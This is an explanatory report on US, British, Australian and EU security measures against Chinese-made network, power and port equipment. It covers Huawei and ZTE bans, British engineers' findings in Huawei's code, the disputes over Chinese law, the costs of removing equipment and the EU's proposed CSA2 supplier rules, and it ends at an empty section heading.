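# Western security actions against Chinese-made network, power and port equipment

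## How equipment can give its maker access, and what counts as evidence

Since 2018 the United States and several of its allies have restricted Chinese-made equipment, starting with telecommunications gear from Huawei and ZTE and later adding port cranes, solar equipment and parts of the high-voltage grid. Proposals made in 2026 would extend the restrictions to AI data centers. Governments fear that a manufacturer, or a state that can give it orders, might use access built into the equipment to spy on the owner or disable the equipment. An AI data center has most of these risks on one site because it relies on transformers, backup batteries, networked cooling machinery and fiber-optic links between processors. A failure in any of these can stop the computing.

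### Remote access and its ordinary uses

A company that sells complicated equipment usually keeps remote access to it after the sale, meaning a connection through which someone off site can read from, update or control the device. The reasons are mostly routine. Technicians read error codes and temperatures to find a fault without a site visit. Firmware, the software stored in a device that runs its hardware, needs updates to correct mistakes and close security holes. The maker may also want to see how the customer ran the machine before paying a warranty claim. Owners often want all this, and the law can require part of it. Article 24 of China's Cybersecurity Law obliges suppliers of network products to keep providing security maintenance for the agreed period, according to a translation by CSET, a Georgetown University research center (*Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*,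 2026).

The same connection can serve a hostile purpose, and the two uses may look alike from outside. When the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecommunications regulator, cut off federal subsidies for Huawei equipment, its *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2020) cited a 2012 congressional investigation that raised concerns about service contracts. A company that manages a customer's network has "authorized access" to it, which someone could exploit "for malicious activity under the guise of legitimate assistance."

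Governments fear four kinds of harm:

- **Spying.** The device copies or reroutes data that passes through it.
- **Shutdown.** Someone off site switches the device off, or loads firmware that stops it working.
- **Physical damage.** A command drives a machine beyond its safe limits of voltage, heat or movement, so that the owner has to repair or replace it.
- **Withheld parts or updates.** The maker stops supplying what the equipment needs to keep running safely.

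Which of these risks matters depends on the product. Spying is a natural worry with routers because they handle their owners' data, while the concern with transformers and cooling pumps, which handle almost none, is shutdown or damage. A maker could also withhold spare parts, which requires no hidden channel, and no inspection of the device could reveal that danger. Commercial rivalry also influences these decisions. Williams (2020), in *Beyond Huawei and TikTok*, argued that American concerns about Chinese technology companies can hardly be reduced to discrete national security risks.

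Owners manage remote access with a firewall, which checks each connection between a site's network and the outside world against a set of rules. An owner who knows about the maker's service connection can allow it only during repairs, record its traffic, or block it permanently. A cellular modem inside the equipment bypasses the firewall because its traffic travels over a mobile phone network instead of the site's network. What an intruder could do through the modem depends on what it is wired to. An intruder might be able to change settings or load new firmware if the modem is connected to the main controller, but could only read temperatures if it is connected to nothing but a temperature sensor.

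This is why modems on port cranes caused alarm, and why a 2025 Reuters report of radios in Chinese inverters (devices that convert direct current from solar panels or batteries into alternating current for the grid) drew so much attention. In *Communications Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2025) quoted the Reuters warning about undocumented channels "that could allow firewalls to be circumvented remotely" and judged the article "short on fact and long on innuendo."

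### Five questions for judging a case

An undocumented communication device is a radio, modem or similar part that the product's papers or purchase contract do not list. Finding one is a reason to investigate. It does not settle what the part is for, since a maker may fit the same circuit board to several products or simply keep poor records. Five questions help to separate what investigators found from what officials inferred or feared:

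1. Does a channel exist? Someone should have found it in a particular product and, ideally, published the model and the method.
2. Did the maker disclose it? A service connection in the manual and the contract is a known risk that the buyer accepted.
3. Who controls it? The maker may hold the passwords and the means of approving updates, but so may a dealer, a cloud provider or the owner.
4. Has anyone publicly shown misuse?
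5. What would misuse do physically? Losing a monitoring screen is a nuisance. Losing the cooling of a large computer hall is much worse.

Public arguments tend to treat the existence of an access channel as evidence of its misuse. In February 2020 American officials told the press that Huawei could enter mobile networks through the interfaces that operators must by law keep for police wiretaps. They said they had known this since 2009. Techdirt's *US Takes Baby Steps Toward Providing Actual Public Evidence Of Huawei Spying* (2020) reports that they declined to say whether they had ever seen Huawei use the access. Taken at face value, the officials' claim describes a capability, with no public evidence that Huawei used it.

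A backdoor is a deliberately placed way into a device that its owner does not know of. An accidental flaw is a vulnerability. Either can let someone break in, but neither proves that anyone intends to. British testers found serious defects in Huawei equipment, but their 2019 report recorded the view of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that these were not "a result of Chinese state interference." The defects were vulnerabilities, and they could have helped any capable attacker, Chinese or not. *Huawei*, a critique by Hawes, a law scholar at the University of Technology Sydney, relies heavily on the Centre's finding.

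The distinction between a backdoor and an accidental flaw is hard to apply in practice. A careful engineer could disguise a backdoor as a mistake. Article 24 of China's Cybersecurity Law also requires suppliers to report vulnerabilities to the authorities, as well as fix them and inform users. If the same product is sold abroad, the Chinese state may learn of an accidental flaw before a foreign owner has fixed it.

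Governments have mostly not waited for proof of misuse. The FCC decides on "the totality of the evidence", which may include classified material and the judgments of other agencies. Its finding against Huawei rested on the company's susceptibility to Chinese pressure, known weaknesses in its products, and warnings from American and allied officials. The Strategist's *Huawei and the ambiguity of China's intelligence and counter-espionage laws*, an Australian commentary from 2018, defended that approach, arguing that the question was whether it was prudent to let such a company build critical infrastructure, regardless of whether its guilt could be proved. Hawes accepts that a ban may be prudent but points out that, without convincing evidence of espionage, it can be justified only by "potential" harm. Hawes adds that a ban gives users a false sense of security, because attackers also break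 into networks without using Huawei equipment.

A buyer doesn't need proof of guilt to choose another supplier. But almost any device that accepts updates from its maker is a potential threat, so a government can't decide which equipment to remove first, or whether removal is worth the cost, on that basis alone.

### What Chinese law requires

The worry about Chinese manufacturers in particular rests largely on a legal argument, which relies mainly on the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017). Article 7 obliges any organization or citizen to "support, assist and cooperate with the state intelligence work" and to keep its secrets. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies require "necessary support, assistance and cooperation", and Article 10 has them operate at home and abroad. Under Article 17, officers may requisition buildings and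 communications equipment. Anyone who obstructs them risks up to fifteen days' detention, or prosecution if the obstruction amounts to a crime.

The law also contains safeguards. Intelligence work must respect human rights and the legitimate interests of organizations (Article 8), officers may not exceed or abuse their powers (Article 19), and anyone may report or sue them for doing so (Article 27).

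China's intelligence law does not define "organization". Carlsson (2025), in *Kinas underrättelselag*, a brief from the Swedish National China Centre, compared the law with its draft of May 2017, which had included a list of bodies such as companies and political parties. The final text dropped the list, apparently so that no organization would fall outside the law. Carlsson concluded that the duty can apply to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese parent companies. It also applies to a foreign company's operations inside China, but not to the parent company abroad.

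The Cybersecurity Law also requires network operators to "provide technical support and assistance" to police and state security agencies that are protecting national security or investigating crimes. This duty is in Article 30 of the version in force since January 2026; older writing cites it as Article 28. It gives weaker support to fears about equipment abroad, because Article 2 confines the law to networks within mainland China and Article 24 forbids suppliers to install malicious programs. The Library of Congress' *China* (2026) noted that the latest amendment widened the law's reach over conduct overseas, but the wider reach concerns people who endanger China's own cybersecurity and creates no duty to help Beijing inside a foreign customer's network.

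Neither law mentions sabotage. The intelligence law describes collecting and handling information to inform decisions and to help prevent or punish threats to the state, so the dispute over Huawei has been about data and backdoors. An order to disable a customer's machines would go further. The FCC covered that possibility only in general terms, finding that the law could reasonably let Beijing compel a Huawei subsidiary to take part in "cyberespionage or other actions contrary to U.S. national security interests."

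### The dispute over the laws' reach

Huawei commissioned a 37-page opinion from Zhong Lun, a Chinese law firm, and submitted it to the FCC in May 2018. Zhong Lun concluded that Chinese law cannot compel Huawei to gather intelligence against its customers' interests. Yang (2019) asked other lawyers about the opinion's main claims for the Financial Times article *Is Huawei compelled by Chinese law to help with espionage?*

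Zhong Lun first claimed that no Chinese law empowers the authorities to demand a backdoor. Lester Ross, a partner at the law firm WilmerHale in Beijing, called this argument "disingenuous" because it avoids the larger question of how Huawei must cooperate with intelligence work. Zhong Lun answered that the law does not compel "malicious activities" and pointed to the protection of companies' legitimate interests. But Yang found no public example of a company refusing such a request except by leaving China, and a partner at a Chinese firm said that the country "does not have such a litigation path." Zhong Lun also claimed that overseas subsidiaries and staff fall outside the law's territorial scope. Paul Haswell of Pinsent Masons in Hong Kong thought this a "red herring" because the state can punish a refusal regardless of the statute.

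Huawei also relied on a review of the opinion by Clifford Chance, a London law firm. Clifford Chance thought the analysis sound but told the Financial Times that it "is not authorised to advise on PRC law". Sinopsis' *Lawfare by proxy* reported that the review contains an explicit disclaimer to the same effect, and that Zhong Lun's founding and managing partner was also the firm's deputy Communist Party secretary. This undermines the description of the advice as independent, but does not make its reading of the statutes wrong.

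Some of Huawei's statements contradict Chinese law. John Suffolk, a Huawei executive, told a British parliamentary committee that no Chinese law obliged the company to work with the government on anything, according to The Express Tribune. Article 7 plainly creates some such obligation. China's vice foreign minister, Zhang Yesui, had acknowledged it in March 2019, while insisting that Beijing asks its companies to "strictly abide by local laws" abroad.

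Donald Clarke, a specialist in Chinese law at George Washington University, gave the fullest scholarly reply. As Reynolds summarized it in *US Legal Expert*, Clarke objected that Zhong Lun and Clifford Chance both treat Chinese courts as independent. "They are an arm of the state," Clarke said, and do not check its power. Following the law of its host country does not protect a subsidiary either, because if the authorities tell the Chinese parent to make its subsidiary act, the parent must obey, and the subsidiary must obey its owner.

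Huawei commissioned a rebuttal and filed it with the FCC in November 2019. The rebuttal called Clarke's interpretation "misguided, and unsupported by evidence." It argued that Huawei could sue under China's Administrative Procedure Law if the government tried to force spyware into its products, and pointed to a public directory with millions of cases in which firms had challenged official acts. Those cases show that companies take officials to court, but they are poor evidence that a company could defeat a secret demand from the security services, which is the situation in dispute. However, in the post introducing Clarke's *The Zhong Lun Declaration* (2019), Clarke noted that Jacques deLisle of the University of Pennsylvania had submitted a statement largely supporting Huawei.

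The FCC sided with the critics. It found the statute vague where a limited law would be specific, and it noted that Huawei's expert had conceded that his opinion did not consider political realities. It also quoted Jerome Cohen, a New York University law professor, who saw "no way Huawei can resist any order" from the state or the Party. The agency added that even if Huawei's managers refused, their refusal might not matter, because an intelligence service could recruit a few technicians instead.

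Hawes disputes this picture of obedience. Chinese companies, private and state-owned, regularly resist Party policies that threaten their profits, and surveys suggest that many owners use the Party committees inside their firms for their own commercial purposes. But resisting a policy campaign is much safer than refusing state security, so this evidence only partly supports his view. His commercial argument is stronger for sabotage than for spying, because spying can stay hidden for years, while a deliberate shutdown of customers' equipment might well be discovered and ruin the maker's export business. A state would have reason to save such an order for a grave crisis, perhaps a war, when it would care less about exports.

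Western governments also compel companies to help them. Yang notes that Microsoft won an appeal against an American demand for data stored in Dublin, after which the United States passed a law to force such disclosures. Hawes cites Australia's 2018 law on access to encrypted communications. The critics' case therefore depends less on the duty to assist than on China's lack of any independent body that could refuse or expose an improper demand. Cory (2026) told a US congressional commission that China has no independent judiciary able to review state access to data and no rule that would reveal when access occurs. This secrecy limits what either side can prove. Huawei has said that no government ever asked it to do intelligence work. If Beijing had asked, Article 7 would have obliged the company to keep the request secret, so the denial carries little weight, but it is not evidence that Beijing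 made a request.

On balance, the critics have the stronger argument that a Chinese company could not refuse. But their conclusion applies to a maker of garden lights as much as to a maker of network switches, and it extends to non-Chinese brands with staff in China. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center (2023), a US agency, warned that the laws may compel Chinese employees of American firms in China to assist intelligence work. In July 2026 the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, used the same reasoning to urge the FCC to stop recognizing test laboratories in China, arguing that even American and allied firms with staff there "can be coerced" (FDD 2026). On that view, an American label on a device assembled in China offers limited reassurance, and a buyer still has to find out what is inside the device and who can access it.

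## Huawei and ZTE in American, British and Australian mobile networks

Huawei and ZTE are the two large Chinese makers of base stations, switches and transmission equipment for phone networks. The United States, Australia and Britain have all shut them out of new mobile networks. American and Australian officials based their decisions mainly on the companies' exposure to pressure from the Chinese government. Britain's ban came later, after engineers in Britain had spent almost ten years examining Huawei's source code. The engineers' published findings are the best technical evidence in the dispute.

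### The American and Australian decisions

In October 2012 the intelligence committee of the US House of Representatives published the results of a year-long investigation of Huawei and ZTE. It had asked the companies about their ties to the Chinese government, the military and the Communist Party, and judged their answers evasive. The committee did not try to review the security of particular products. The public version of its report contained no example of a backdoor, although a classified annex held further material. The committee urged federal agencies and their contractors to keep both companies' equipment out of government systems, and private carriers to buy from other suppliers. Huawei dismissed the findings as rumor and speculation.

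The advice to private carriers was not binding. The biggest American carriers largely avoided the two suppliers, but many small ones, often in rural areas, kept buying their equipment because it was cheap. In August 2018 Congress barred federal agencies from buying it.

The same month, the Australian government told carriers that buying from suppliers likely to be subject to "extrajudicial directions from a foreign government" might leave a 5G network open to unauthorized access or interference. The statement named no company, but Huawei announced that the government had barred it and ZTE from supplying 5G technology.

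Australia's reasoning was based on how 5G changes the layout of a mobile network. A network has a core of central computers, which check who subscribers are, set up connections and route traffic, and an edge of thousands of base stations, which exchange radio signals with phones. In older networks, an operator could buy base stations from a distrusted supplier but keep that supplier out of the core, so that a compromised device would affect a limited area. 5G operators can run core functions as software on ordinary computers and place some of those functions near the base stations to shorten delays, so Australian officials expected the separation between core and edge to fade. Mike Burgess, then head of the country's signals intelligence agency, argued in a speech that October that a threat anywhere in a 5G network would become a threat to all of it. The government said it had found no combination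 of technical controls that would reduce the risk enough.

This argument rested on network design and foreign law, not on evidence of wrongdoing by Huawei. In December 2021 Bloomberg reported that, according to former officials, Australian intelligence had traced a 2012 breach of a carrier's network to a Huawei software update containing malicious code. Huawei denied it. If the account is right, it is the clearest known case of someone abusing a Chinese supplier's access, but it relies on the recollections of former officials, and no government has published the evidence.

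### What British engineers found in Huawei's code

Britain had chosen to buy Huawei equipment and inspect it. In November 2010 Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, under an agreement with the British government. Huawei owned the center, but Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, later directed its work. Staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. The head of the NCSC chaired an oversight board that reported on the center every year, and a Huawei executive was deputy chair.

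Huawei's ownership of the center that inspected its products invited suspicion, so the accounting firm Ernst & Young audited the center's independence each year. It found no major concerns. The HCSEC Oversight Board, whose members included a Huawei executive, agreed unanimously on its harshest report, the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019). In *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019), the law firm Skadden called it the most detailed public statement of concern about Huawei's security by any government up to then.

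In 2018 the center, with 38 staff, completed 39 evaluations of single products and three of systems that operators had assembled from several products. It reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other problems to British operators. Many were elementary, such as factory-set passwords, weak encryption, and code that let an overlong message from outside overwrite the device's memory. Some flaws the center had already reported remained in newer versions. The board concluded that there were "serious and systematic defects in Huawei's software engineering and cyber security competence."

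The engineers looked especially closely at the software of a 4G base station. They compared two major versions, because Huawei had meant the later one to include all its improvements. One test concerned OpenSSL, a free software library that many products use to encrypt connections. A well-maintained product contains one current copy, so programmers need to fix each flaw only once. The earlier version contained 70 complete copies of four different OpenSSL releases and 304 partial copies. The later version had six complete copies and 17 partial ones, but it still appeared to contain code with ten publicly known flaws, some dating from 2006.

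Another test concerned the way the software copies data in memory. Programmers can use functions that check whether the data will fit into the space set aside for it, or older functions that do not check. The older ones are a classic source of break-ins, and Huawei's own rules forbade them. The engineers counted both kinds on a circuit board that handles messages from untrusted sources:

| Task | Calls to safe functions | Calls to unsafe functions | Unsafe share |
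|---|---|---|---|
| Copying blocks of memory | over 5,000 | over 600 | about 11% |
| Copying text | over 1,400 | over 400 | about 22% |
| Formatting text | over 2,000 | almost 200 | about 9% |

They also found lines in the source code that redefined a safe function's name so that it ran the unsafe version. A reviewer who searched the code for forbidden functions would have missed calls made this way. The board wrote that developers "may be actively working to hide bad coding practice."

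The NCSC interpreted that discovery as programmers evading a company rule rather than as sabotage. In 2020 it repeated its view that the Chinese state was not behind the defects. But it warned that an attacker who knew of the flaws and could reach the equipment might read users' traffic, reconfigure parts of a network or stop it working properly. Most British operators had laid out their networks in a way that made the equipment harder to reach.

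Huawei's repairs sometimes caused new problems. In 2019 the center found critical flaws in equipment that connects homes and offices to fixed-line networks, and operators had to take what the HCSEC Oversight Board (2020) called "extraordinary action" to protect themselves. Huawei issued a patch on time but added a command that switched off other layers of protection. To the NCSC's knowledge, nobody had exploited the flaws in Britain. Also in 2019, the center withheld the full details of a flaw of national significance from Huawei until British operators could deal with it. Normally it told Huawei at once, since only the manufacturer could write the repair, even though this meant reporting serious flaws to a distrusted supplier.

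### Matching the source code to the shipped software

Network equipment runs binaries, which are executable files that the manufacturer creates from source code in a build process. Inspecting the source code reveals little about a network if its equipment runs a binary built from different code. The center therefore tried to build each product itself and compare the result with the software that Huawei shipped, a check known as binary equivalence.

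The first attempt, in 2011, failed because Huawei's headquarters had sent only the parts of the code for features that British operators had bought. Huawei seems to have sent the full code only from 2017. By the end of 2018 the center had managed a repeatable build of one product, but no British operator could install that version. The board traced the trouble to Huawei's build process. Build machines still held leftovers from earlier jobs, some outdated tools could produce different output from the same input, and components with the same version number had different contents. The board concluded that nobody could be confident that the code inspected in Banbury was exactly the code running in British networks.

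In 2019 the center matched eight builds to their source code, and Huawei promised to make the same check possible for all network products sold to British carriers from December 2020. But each match still required a special project, and the four mobile operators were using five different versions of Huawei's 5G base station software, each of which the center had to analyze separately. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021) credited Huawei with fixing every vulnerability the center reported in 2020, but found no overall improvement in the quality of the software.

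Huawei's rotating chairman, Guo Ping, said the 2019 findings showed that "Huawei's equipment has no backdoors", according to Huawei (2019). The findings did not show this, because the NCSC had given an opinion only on the origin of the defects it found, and at the time it could not confirm which code the installed equipment was running. Huawei also accepted the criticism of its engineering and promised to spend $2 billion over five years on improvements, but in 2020 the NCSC had still seen no credible plan for the money.

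The NCSC held that Huawei fell short of good industry practice. Britain published no equivalent study of Huawei's main rivals, the Nordic companies Ericsson and Nokia, so outsiders cannot tell from the published record how far they fell short too.

### Britain's capped role for Huawei

In January 2020 the British government decided to let Huawei keep a limited role in 5G networks. The NCSC (2020) issued the detailed advice, which classed Huawei as a high-risk supplier. Governments use this term for a company they judge open to pressure from a foreign state, whatever the technical quality of its products, but the NCSC's criteria also included quality. It cited Huawei's poor engineering, its large share of the British market, China's intelligence law and Chinese cyberattacks on Britain.

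Under the advice, operators were to keep high-risk suppliers out of the core and away from certain sites important to national security. Elsewhere in a 5G network, such a supplier's equipment could make up at most 35 percent of the base stations and carry at most 35 percent of the traffic. Operators were never to use two high-risk suppliers in one network, and could use one only if the NCSC ran a plan for managing that supplier's risks. Huawei was the only company with such a plan. This excluded ZTE, which the NCSC had already warned operators against in April 2018.

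British and Australian officials assessed the same technology but disagreed about whether an operator could still isolate its sensitive parts. The NCSC defined the core by what the software does. It barred high-risk suppliers from more than a dozen 5G functions, including the one that forwards users' data, even if an operator moved those functions next to a base station. It also barred these suppliers from the systems that run and coordinate the software. The approach answers much of the Australian objection in principle, but it requires each operator to know at all times what is running where, which is difficult as networks turn into software.

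The NCSC went no further than the 35 percent cap because it was balancing the danger of relying on Huawei against the danger of having too few suppliers. Few companies make 5G base stations, and a network that depends on one manufacturer can fail everywhere at once if that manufacturer's equipment has a serious fault.

### How American chip rules changed the British decision

The compromise lasted less than six months, and its undoing began with American trade restrictions. On May 16, 2019, the United States had put Huawei on its Entity List, which restricts the sale of American technology to named companies. The NCSC's analysis explained that the listing did limited damage, since in most cases it did not cover foreign-made goods with 25 percent or less controlled American content. Huawei told the NCSC that it had stockpiled parts in advance, and it replaced many American components with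 chips designed by its subsidiary HiSilicon. Washington also issued a temporary license for some transactions, including certain network maintenance, and repeatedly extended it, eventually to August 2020, according to the International Trade Compliance Update. The NCSC took the listing into account in January 2020 and still thought the risk manageable.

A rule of May 15, 2020, closed the gap. It covered Huawei-designed chips made anywhere in the world with controlled American equipment, regardless of the chips' share of American content, and it restricted Huawei's use of American design software. Because chip designers and factories everywhere relied on American tools, the NCSC concluded that no supplier could legally make HiSilicon's chips for Huawei without an American license, which it thought Washington was unlikely to grant.

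The NCSC then worked through what Huawei might do next:

- It could ignore the rule. Huawei said it would not, and Washington might have answered with a denial order, which cuts a company off from American technology altogether. ZTE had received one in April 2018 for breaking a settlement over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea, and stopped most of its business until the order was lifted that July.
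- It could redesign its products around general-purpose chips from other companies. The NCSC thought this fraught with risk, and Huawei's record in software gave it no confidence that the company could manage the change safely.
- It could make chips without American technology. The NCSC said that such a project would normally take decades. The results would come from new and untested tools, made in a hurry, which the evaluation center might never be able to check.
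- It could wait for Washington to relent, which the NCSC did not expect.

The sanctions also affected the center that inspected Huawei's equipment. It belonged to Huawei's British subsidiary, which was also on the Entity List, so Huawei might not have been able to send it products and designs for testing. Huawei and the NCSC avoided this problem in November 2020 by moving the center into a separate company.

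On July 14, 2020, the British government announced that operators could not buy new Huawei 5G equipment after 2020 and had to remove any they already had by the end of 2027. The NCSC argued that Huawei would have to change its products in ways that British engineers could not check. Its published reasons did not include a newly discovered backdoor or new evidence of spying. In *UK bans Huawei starting with 5G and Europe may follow*, the law firm Freshfields described the timing as "driven largely" by the May rule.

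The NCSC's analysis supports the ban on new purchases better than it supports the removal of installed equipment. Its plan for managing Huawei's risks continued to cover 5G equipment already installed, and even unsold equipment made before the sanctions, though the NCSC did worry that a later American measure might stop Huawei from maintaining the installed equipment. Politics probably helps explain why the government ordered the removal anyway. Washington had pressed Britain for a ban, and dozens of the government's own members of parliament had rebelled over Huawei in March. The British reversal does not independently confirm American claims about Huawei's intentions, because the danger Britain acted on resulted largely from American policy.

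### The cost and pace of removal

Oliver Dowden, the minister responsible, estimated that the decision would cost up to £2 billion and delay Britain's 5G networks by up to two years, according to ITPro's *UK gov bans Huawei from 5G network in major U-turn*. The decision did not cover Huawei's equipment in 2G, 3G and 4G networks. In 2022 the government made the policy legally binding on 35 operators and set interim deadlines, according to ISPreview's *BT Miss Deadline to Remove All Huawei Kit from UK Core Network* (2024). Operators that failed to comply risked fines of up to 10 percent of revenue or £100,000 a day.

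BT, Britain's largest telecom company, met the 35 percent cap for its 5G base stations in July 2023 but did not meet the order to remove all Huawei equipment from its core network by the end of that year. It had removed 99 percent by then. The rest managed customers' data bundles and carried no traffic, BT's security chief said in Data Center Dynamics' *BT edges closer to Huawei removal from core network*. BT had to build a new system to manage the bundles before it could remove the old equipment. Small remnants like this can take longer to remove than the bulk of the equipment because other systems depend on them.

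In January 2026, the final deadline for replacing Huawei equipment was still the end of 2027, but the work had taken longer than the industry expected, according to *Huawei swap-out blamed as London 5G lags UK rivals* (Tarre, 2026). A connectivity specialist quoted in the article partly blamed the replacement work for London's 5G falling behind other British cities. The telecom regulator, Ofcom, still owes the government two progress reports, one in 2026 and one in 2028, after the deadline.

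The United States ordered the removal of Huawei and ZTE equipment before it had secured enough money to pay for it. The Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act of 2019 required the FCC to reimburse smaller carriers for replacing the equipment. It also created the Covered List, the FCC's list of equipment and services judged an unacceptable national security risk. Congress initially provided $1.9 billion, about 38 percent of the $4.98 billion in approved cost estimates, according to the FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026). Congress did not let the FCC borrow the missing $3.08 billion until December 2024. Most carriers then had until May 8, 2026, to finish.

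By June 15, 2026, carriers had certified that the equipment was gone in 53 of 126 projects, or 42 percent, up from 13 projects in December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress* (2026). The full funding therefore seems to have made a large difference. The FCC had approved about $1.5 billion in claims by the end of May. It gave 26 companies more time in May and another four in June. In the latest round of updates, about 35 percent of carriers reported trouble getting replacement equipment, twice the share six months earlier. Others were short of workers, delayed by weather, or waiting for permits, including some to work on federal land.

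Those figures cover only companies with two million customers or fewer. The FCC first refused applications from Level 3 Communications, a larger network operator, because it lacked the money to fund them. It later gave the company enough to cover about 30 percent of its approved costs, and the company has until May 2027 to finish the work. More than thirteen years after the House committee's warning, American networks were still running equipment that the American government considers an unacceptable risk, and for much of that time a lack of money delayed its removal.

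The FCC moved faster against companies that sell phone and internet service, whose licenses it could withdraw without requiring anyone to replace radios on towers. Between 2021 and 2022 it withdrew the American operating licenses of China Telecom, China Unicom and two other Chinese state-controlled carriers, according to the commission's *Protecting Against National Security Threats in Domestic Telecommunications Service* (2026).

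### The objection from Salt Typhoon

Critics of the bans can point to the worst known breach of American phone networks, carried out by a hacking group backed by the Chinese state. The public learned of the group, which security researchers named Salt Typhoon, in 2024. In a letter to the FCC published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2025), Senator Maria Cantwell cited American officials who said the intrusions had let China "geolocate millions of individuals" and "record phone calls at will." The targets included Donald Trump and JD Vance during the 2024 campaign. The hackers reached at least 200 American organizations and operated in 80 countries.

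The hackers do not appear to have needed Chinese equipment. A joint advisory from American and allied agencies in 2025 listed flaws that the hackers had exploited in products from three American companies, Cisco, Ivanti and Palo Alto Networks. They also used ordinary hacking to reach police wiretap systems, the route that American officials had said in 2020 was open to Huawei, and the FBI confirmed that they had copied information from those systems.

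A ban on Chinese equipment might remove one of several ways into a network, though it clearly does not keep Chinese intelligence out. The NCSC assumed in 2020 that hackers would attack British networks and that some would succeed. It was preparing general security rules to make that less likely, but it said those rules were not designed to deal fully with hostile states or high-risk suppliers. A supplier starts with advantages that an outside hacker has to work for, including the source code, knowledge of unrepaired flaws, and a trusted channel for sending updates. The risk from Huawei's equipment therefore adds to the risk from flaws in Cisco routers, and removing either one would leave the other in place.

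Salt Typhoon also supports part of the case for the bans, because it shows that Chinese intelligence will exploit a foreign phone network when it can. But it weakens the claim that Beijing needs Huawei's help to spy. If hackers can get in through American products, an order to Huawei would bring China less new information. A supplier's advantage may be larger for sabotage. A network's owner can try to expel an intruder, though this is difficult, but has to replace a manufacturer's equipment to stop depending on it, which has been slow in the American program.

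Although the risks add up, a government still has to choose which one to spend money on first. The United States set aside almost $5 billion to replace equipment, mostly in small networks. Large carriers faced lighter demands after the hack. In January 2025 the FCC ruled that an existing wiretap law required carriers to secure their networks against unlawful access. The carriers lobbied against the ruling. Cantwell defended it in her letter and complained that AT&T and Verizon had not given her proof that the hackers were gone. The FCC withdrew the ruling two days after she wrote.

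## The European Union's rules on high-risk telecom suppliers

The European Union's 27 member states share a single market, but each is responsible for its own national security, and their policies on Huawei and ZTE have varied widely. In January 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed a law that would make mobile operators in every member state remove equipment from high-risk suppliers. By early December the national governments had reportedly rejected one of its main mechanisms, formally designating dangerous countries, but kept the power to ban individual companies.

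### The voluntary toolbox

In January 2020, the same week that Britain announced its 35 percent cap, the Commission and the member states published the 5G security toolbox, a set of voluntary measures that named no company or country. It advised governments to assess how exposed each supplier was to pressure from a foreign state, and to restrict high-risk suppliers or exclude them from the most sensitive parts of a network. It also advised operators to buy from several manufacturers.

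In June 2023 the European Commission said that only ten member states had restricted or excluded high-risk suppliers, and that Huawei and ZTE posed materially higher risks than other 5G suppliers.

Germany acted late, negotiating an agreement in 2024 with Deutsche Telekom, Vodafone and Telefónica Deutschland. The operators are to remove critical Huawei and ZTE components from their core networks by the end of 2026 and replace the Chinese software that manages their radio and transport networks by the end of 2029. They may keep the radios themselves, which matters a great deal because Huawei equipment was still at roughly 60 percent of the country's 5G radio sites in late 2024, according to The Next Web's *Germany and Spain push back on Brussels' plans to ban Huawei gear*.

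A 2022 Spanish law lets the government designate high-risk 5G suppliers, but by mid-2025 it had not designated Huawei as one. In July 2025, Spanish media reported that the interior ministry had contracts worth about €12 million for Huawei equipment to store recordings from court-ordered wiretaps. A few weeks later, the government canceled a €10 million contract for Huawei equipment in a research network. None of these contracts was for 5G, so the toolbox did not apply, but the wiretap contracts suggest that the government did not share the Commission's view of Huawei.

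Both governments have resisted turning the recommendations into binding law. The Commission favors doing so because a weakly protected country can endanger its neighbors, since serious incidents often spread across borders, and because companies face different rules in each country. It considered issuing more voluntary toolboxes or making only the 5G toolbox compulsory, but chose a law covering supply chains in every critical sector.

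### How CSA2 would designate countries and suppliers

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), published on January 20 and known as CSA2, would replace the EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019. Its supply-chain rules deal with "non-technical" risks. According to the regulatory research firm Cullen International, these include overdependence on one supplier and the chance that a foreign government will push a supplier to disrupt a service or hide vulnerabilities in a product.

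The process would normally start with a risk assessment. The Commission, or any three member states, could ask a standing group of national cybersecurity authorities to examine a supply chain. The group would have six months to identify the important assets, the likely attackers and possible countermeasures. If the Commission saw a significant threat, it could consult the member states and do the assessment itself.

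Next, the Commission could designate a country outside the EU as a cybersecurity concern if it found a "serious and structural" non-technical risk there. Article 100 tells it to consider:

- whether law or practice makes companies report vulnerabilities to the authorities before anyone is known to have exploited them
- whether the country lacks courts and democratic controls that could correct the problem
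- whether hackers working from the country have carried out malicious campaigns that its government will not or cannot help to stop
- the findings of European, national or international assessments.

The proposal names no country, as Agence Europe's *Revision of Cybersecurity Act already drawing criticism from China and Huawei* noted, but the listed criteria closely match China's circumstances, including its vulnerability-reporting rule, its lack of independent courts and the Salt Typhoon campaign. Outsiders can check most of the criteria, and none requires evidence that a manufacturer has misused its own products.

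The Commission would make the designation through an implementing act, a decision that first goes to a vote in a committee of national representatives. A large enough majority of the committee could block the act, but no single government could do so alone.

A supplier would then become high-risk because of who owns or controls it. The Commission would list the companies that sell the relevant equipment and check where they are established and who has decisive influence over them, directly or through intermediate companies. Having executive management in the designated country would also count as control, according to Cullen International. If a company failed to answer questions in time, the Commission could assume that it was controlled from that country. Suppliers could respond to the preliminary findings, but only on establishment, ownership and control. The listing would not depend on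 engineering quality, such as whether a supplier's code had defects like those British engineers found in Huawei's.

Some penalties would apply automatically to high-risk suppliers. They could not hold a European cybersecurity certificate or help write European cybersecurity standards, and they would lose access to EU funding programs and to public contracts for equipment used in key assets.

Article 105 offers an exemption from the bans on use and public contracts. The supplier would have to present "clear evidence" that its safeguards rule out any undue interference by its home country. In *The CSA2 digital sovereignty or protectionism*, the law firm CMS thought this threshold hard to meet. A Chinese company may be unable to meet it if, as critics of Chinese law argue, the company could not refuse an order from Beijing.

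### What telecom operators would have to remove

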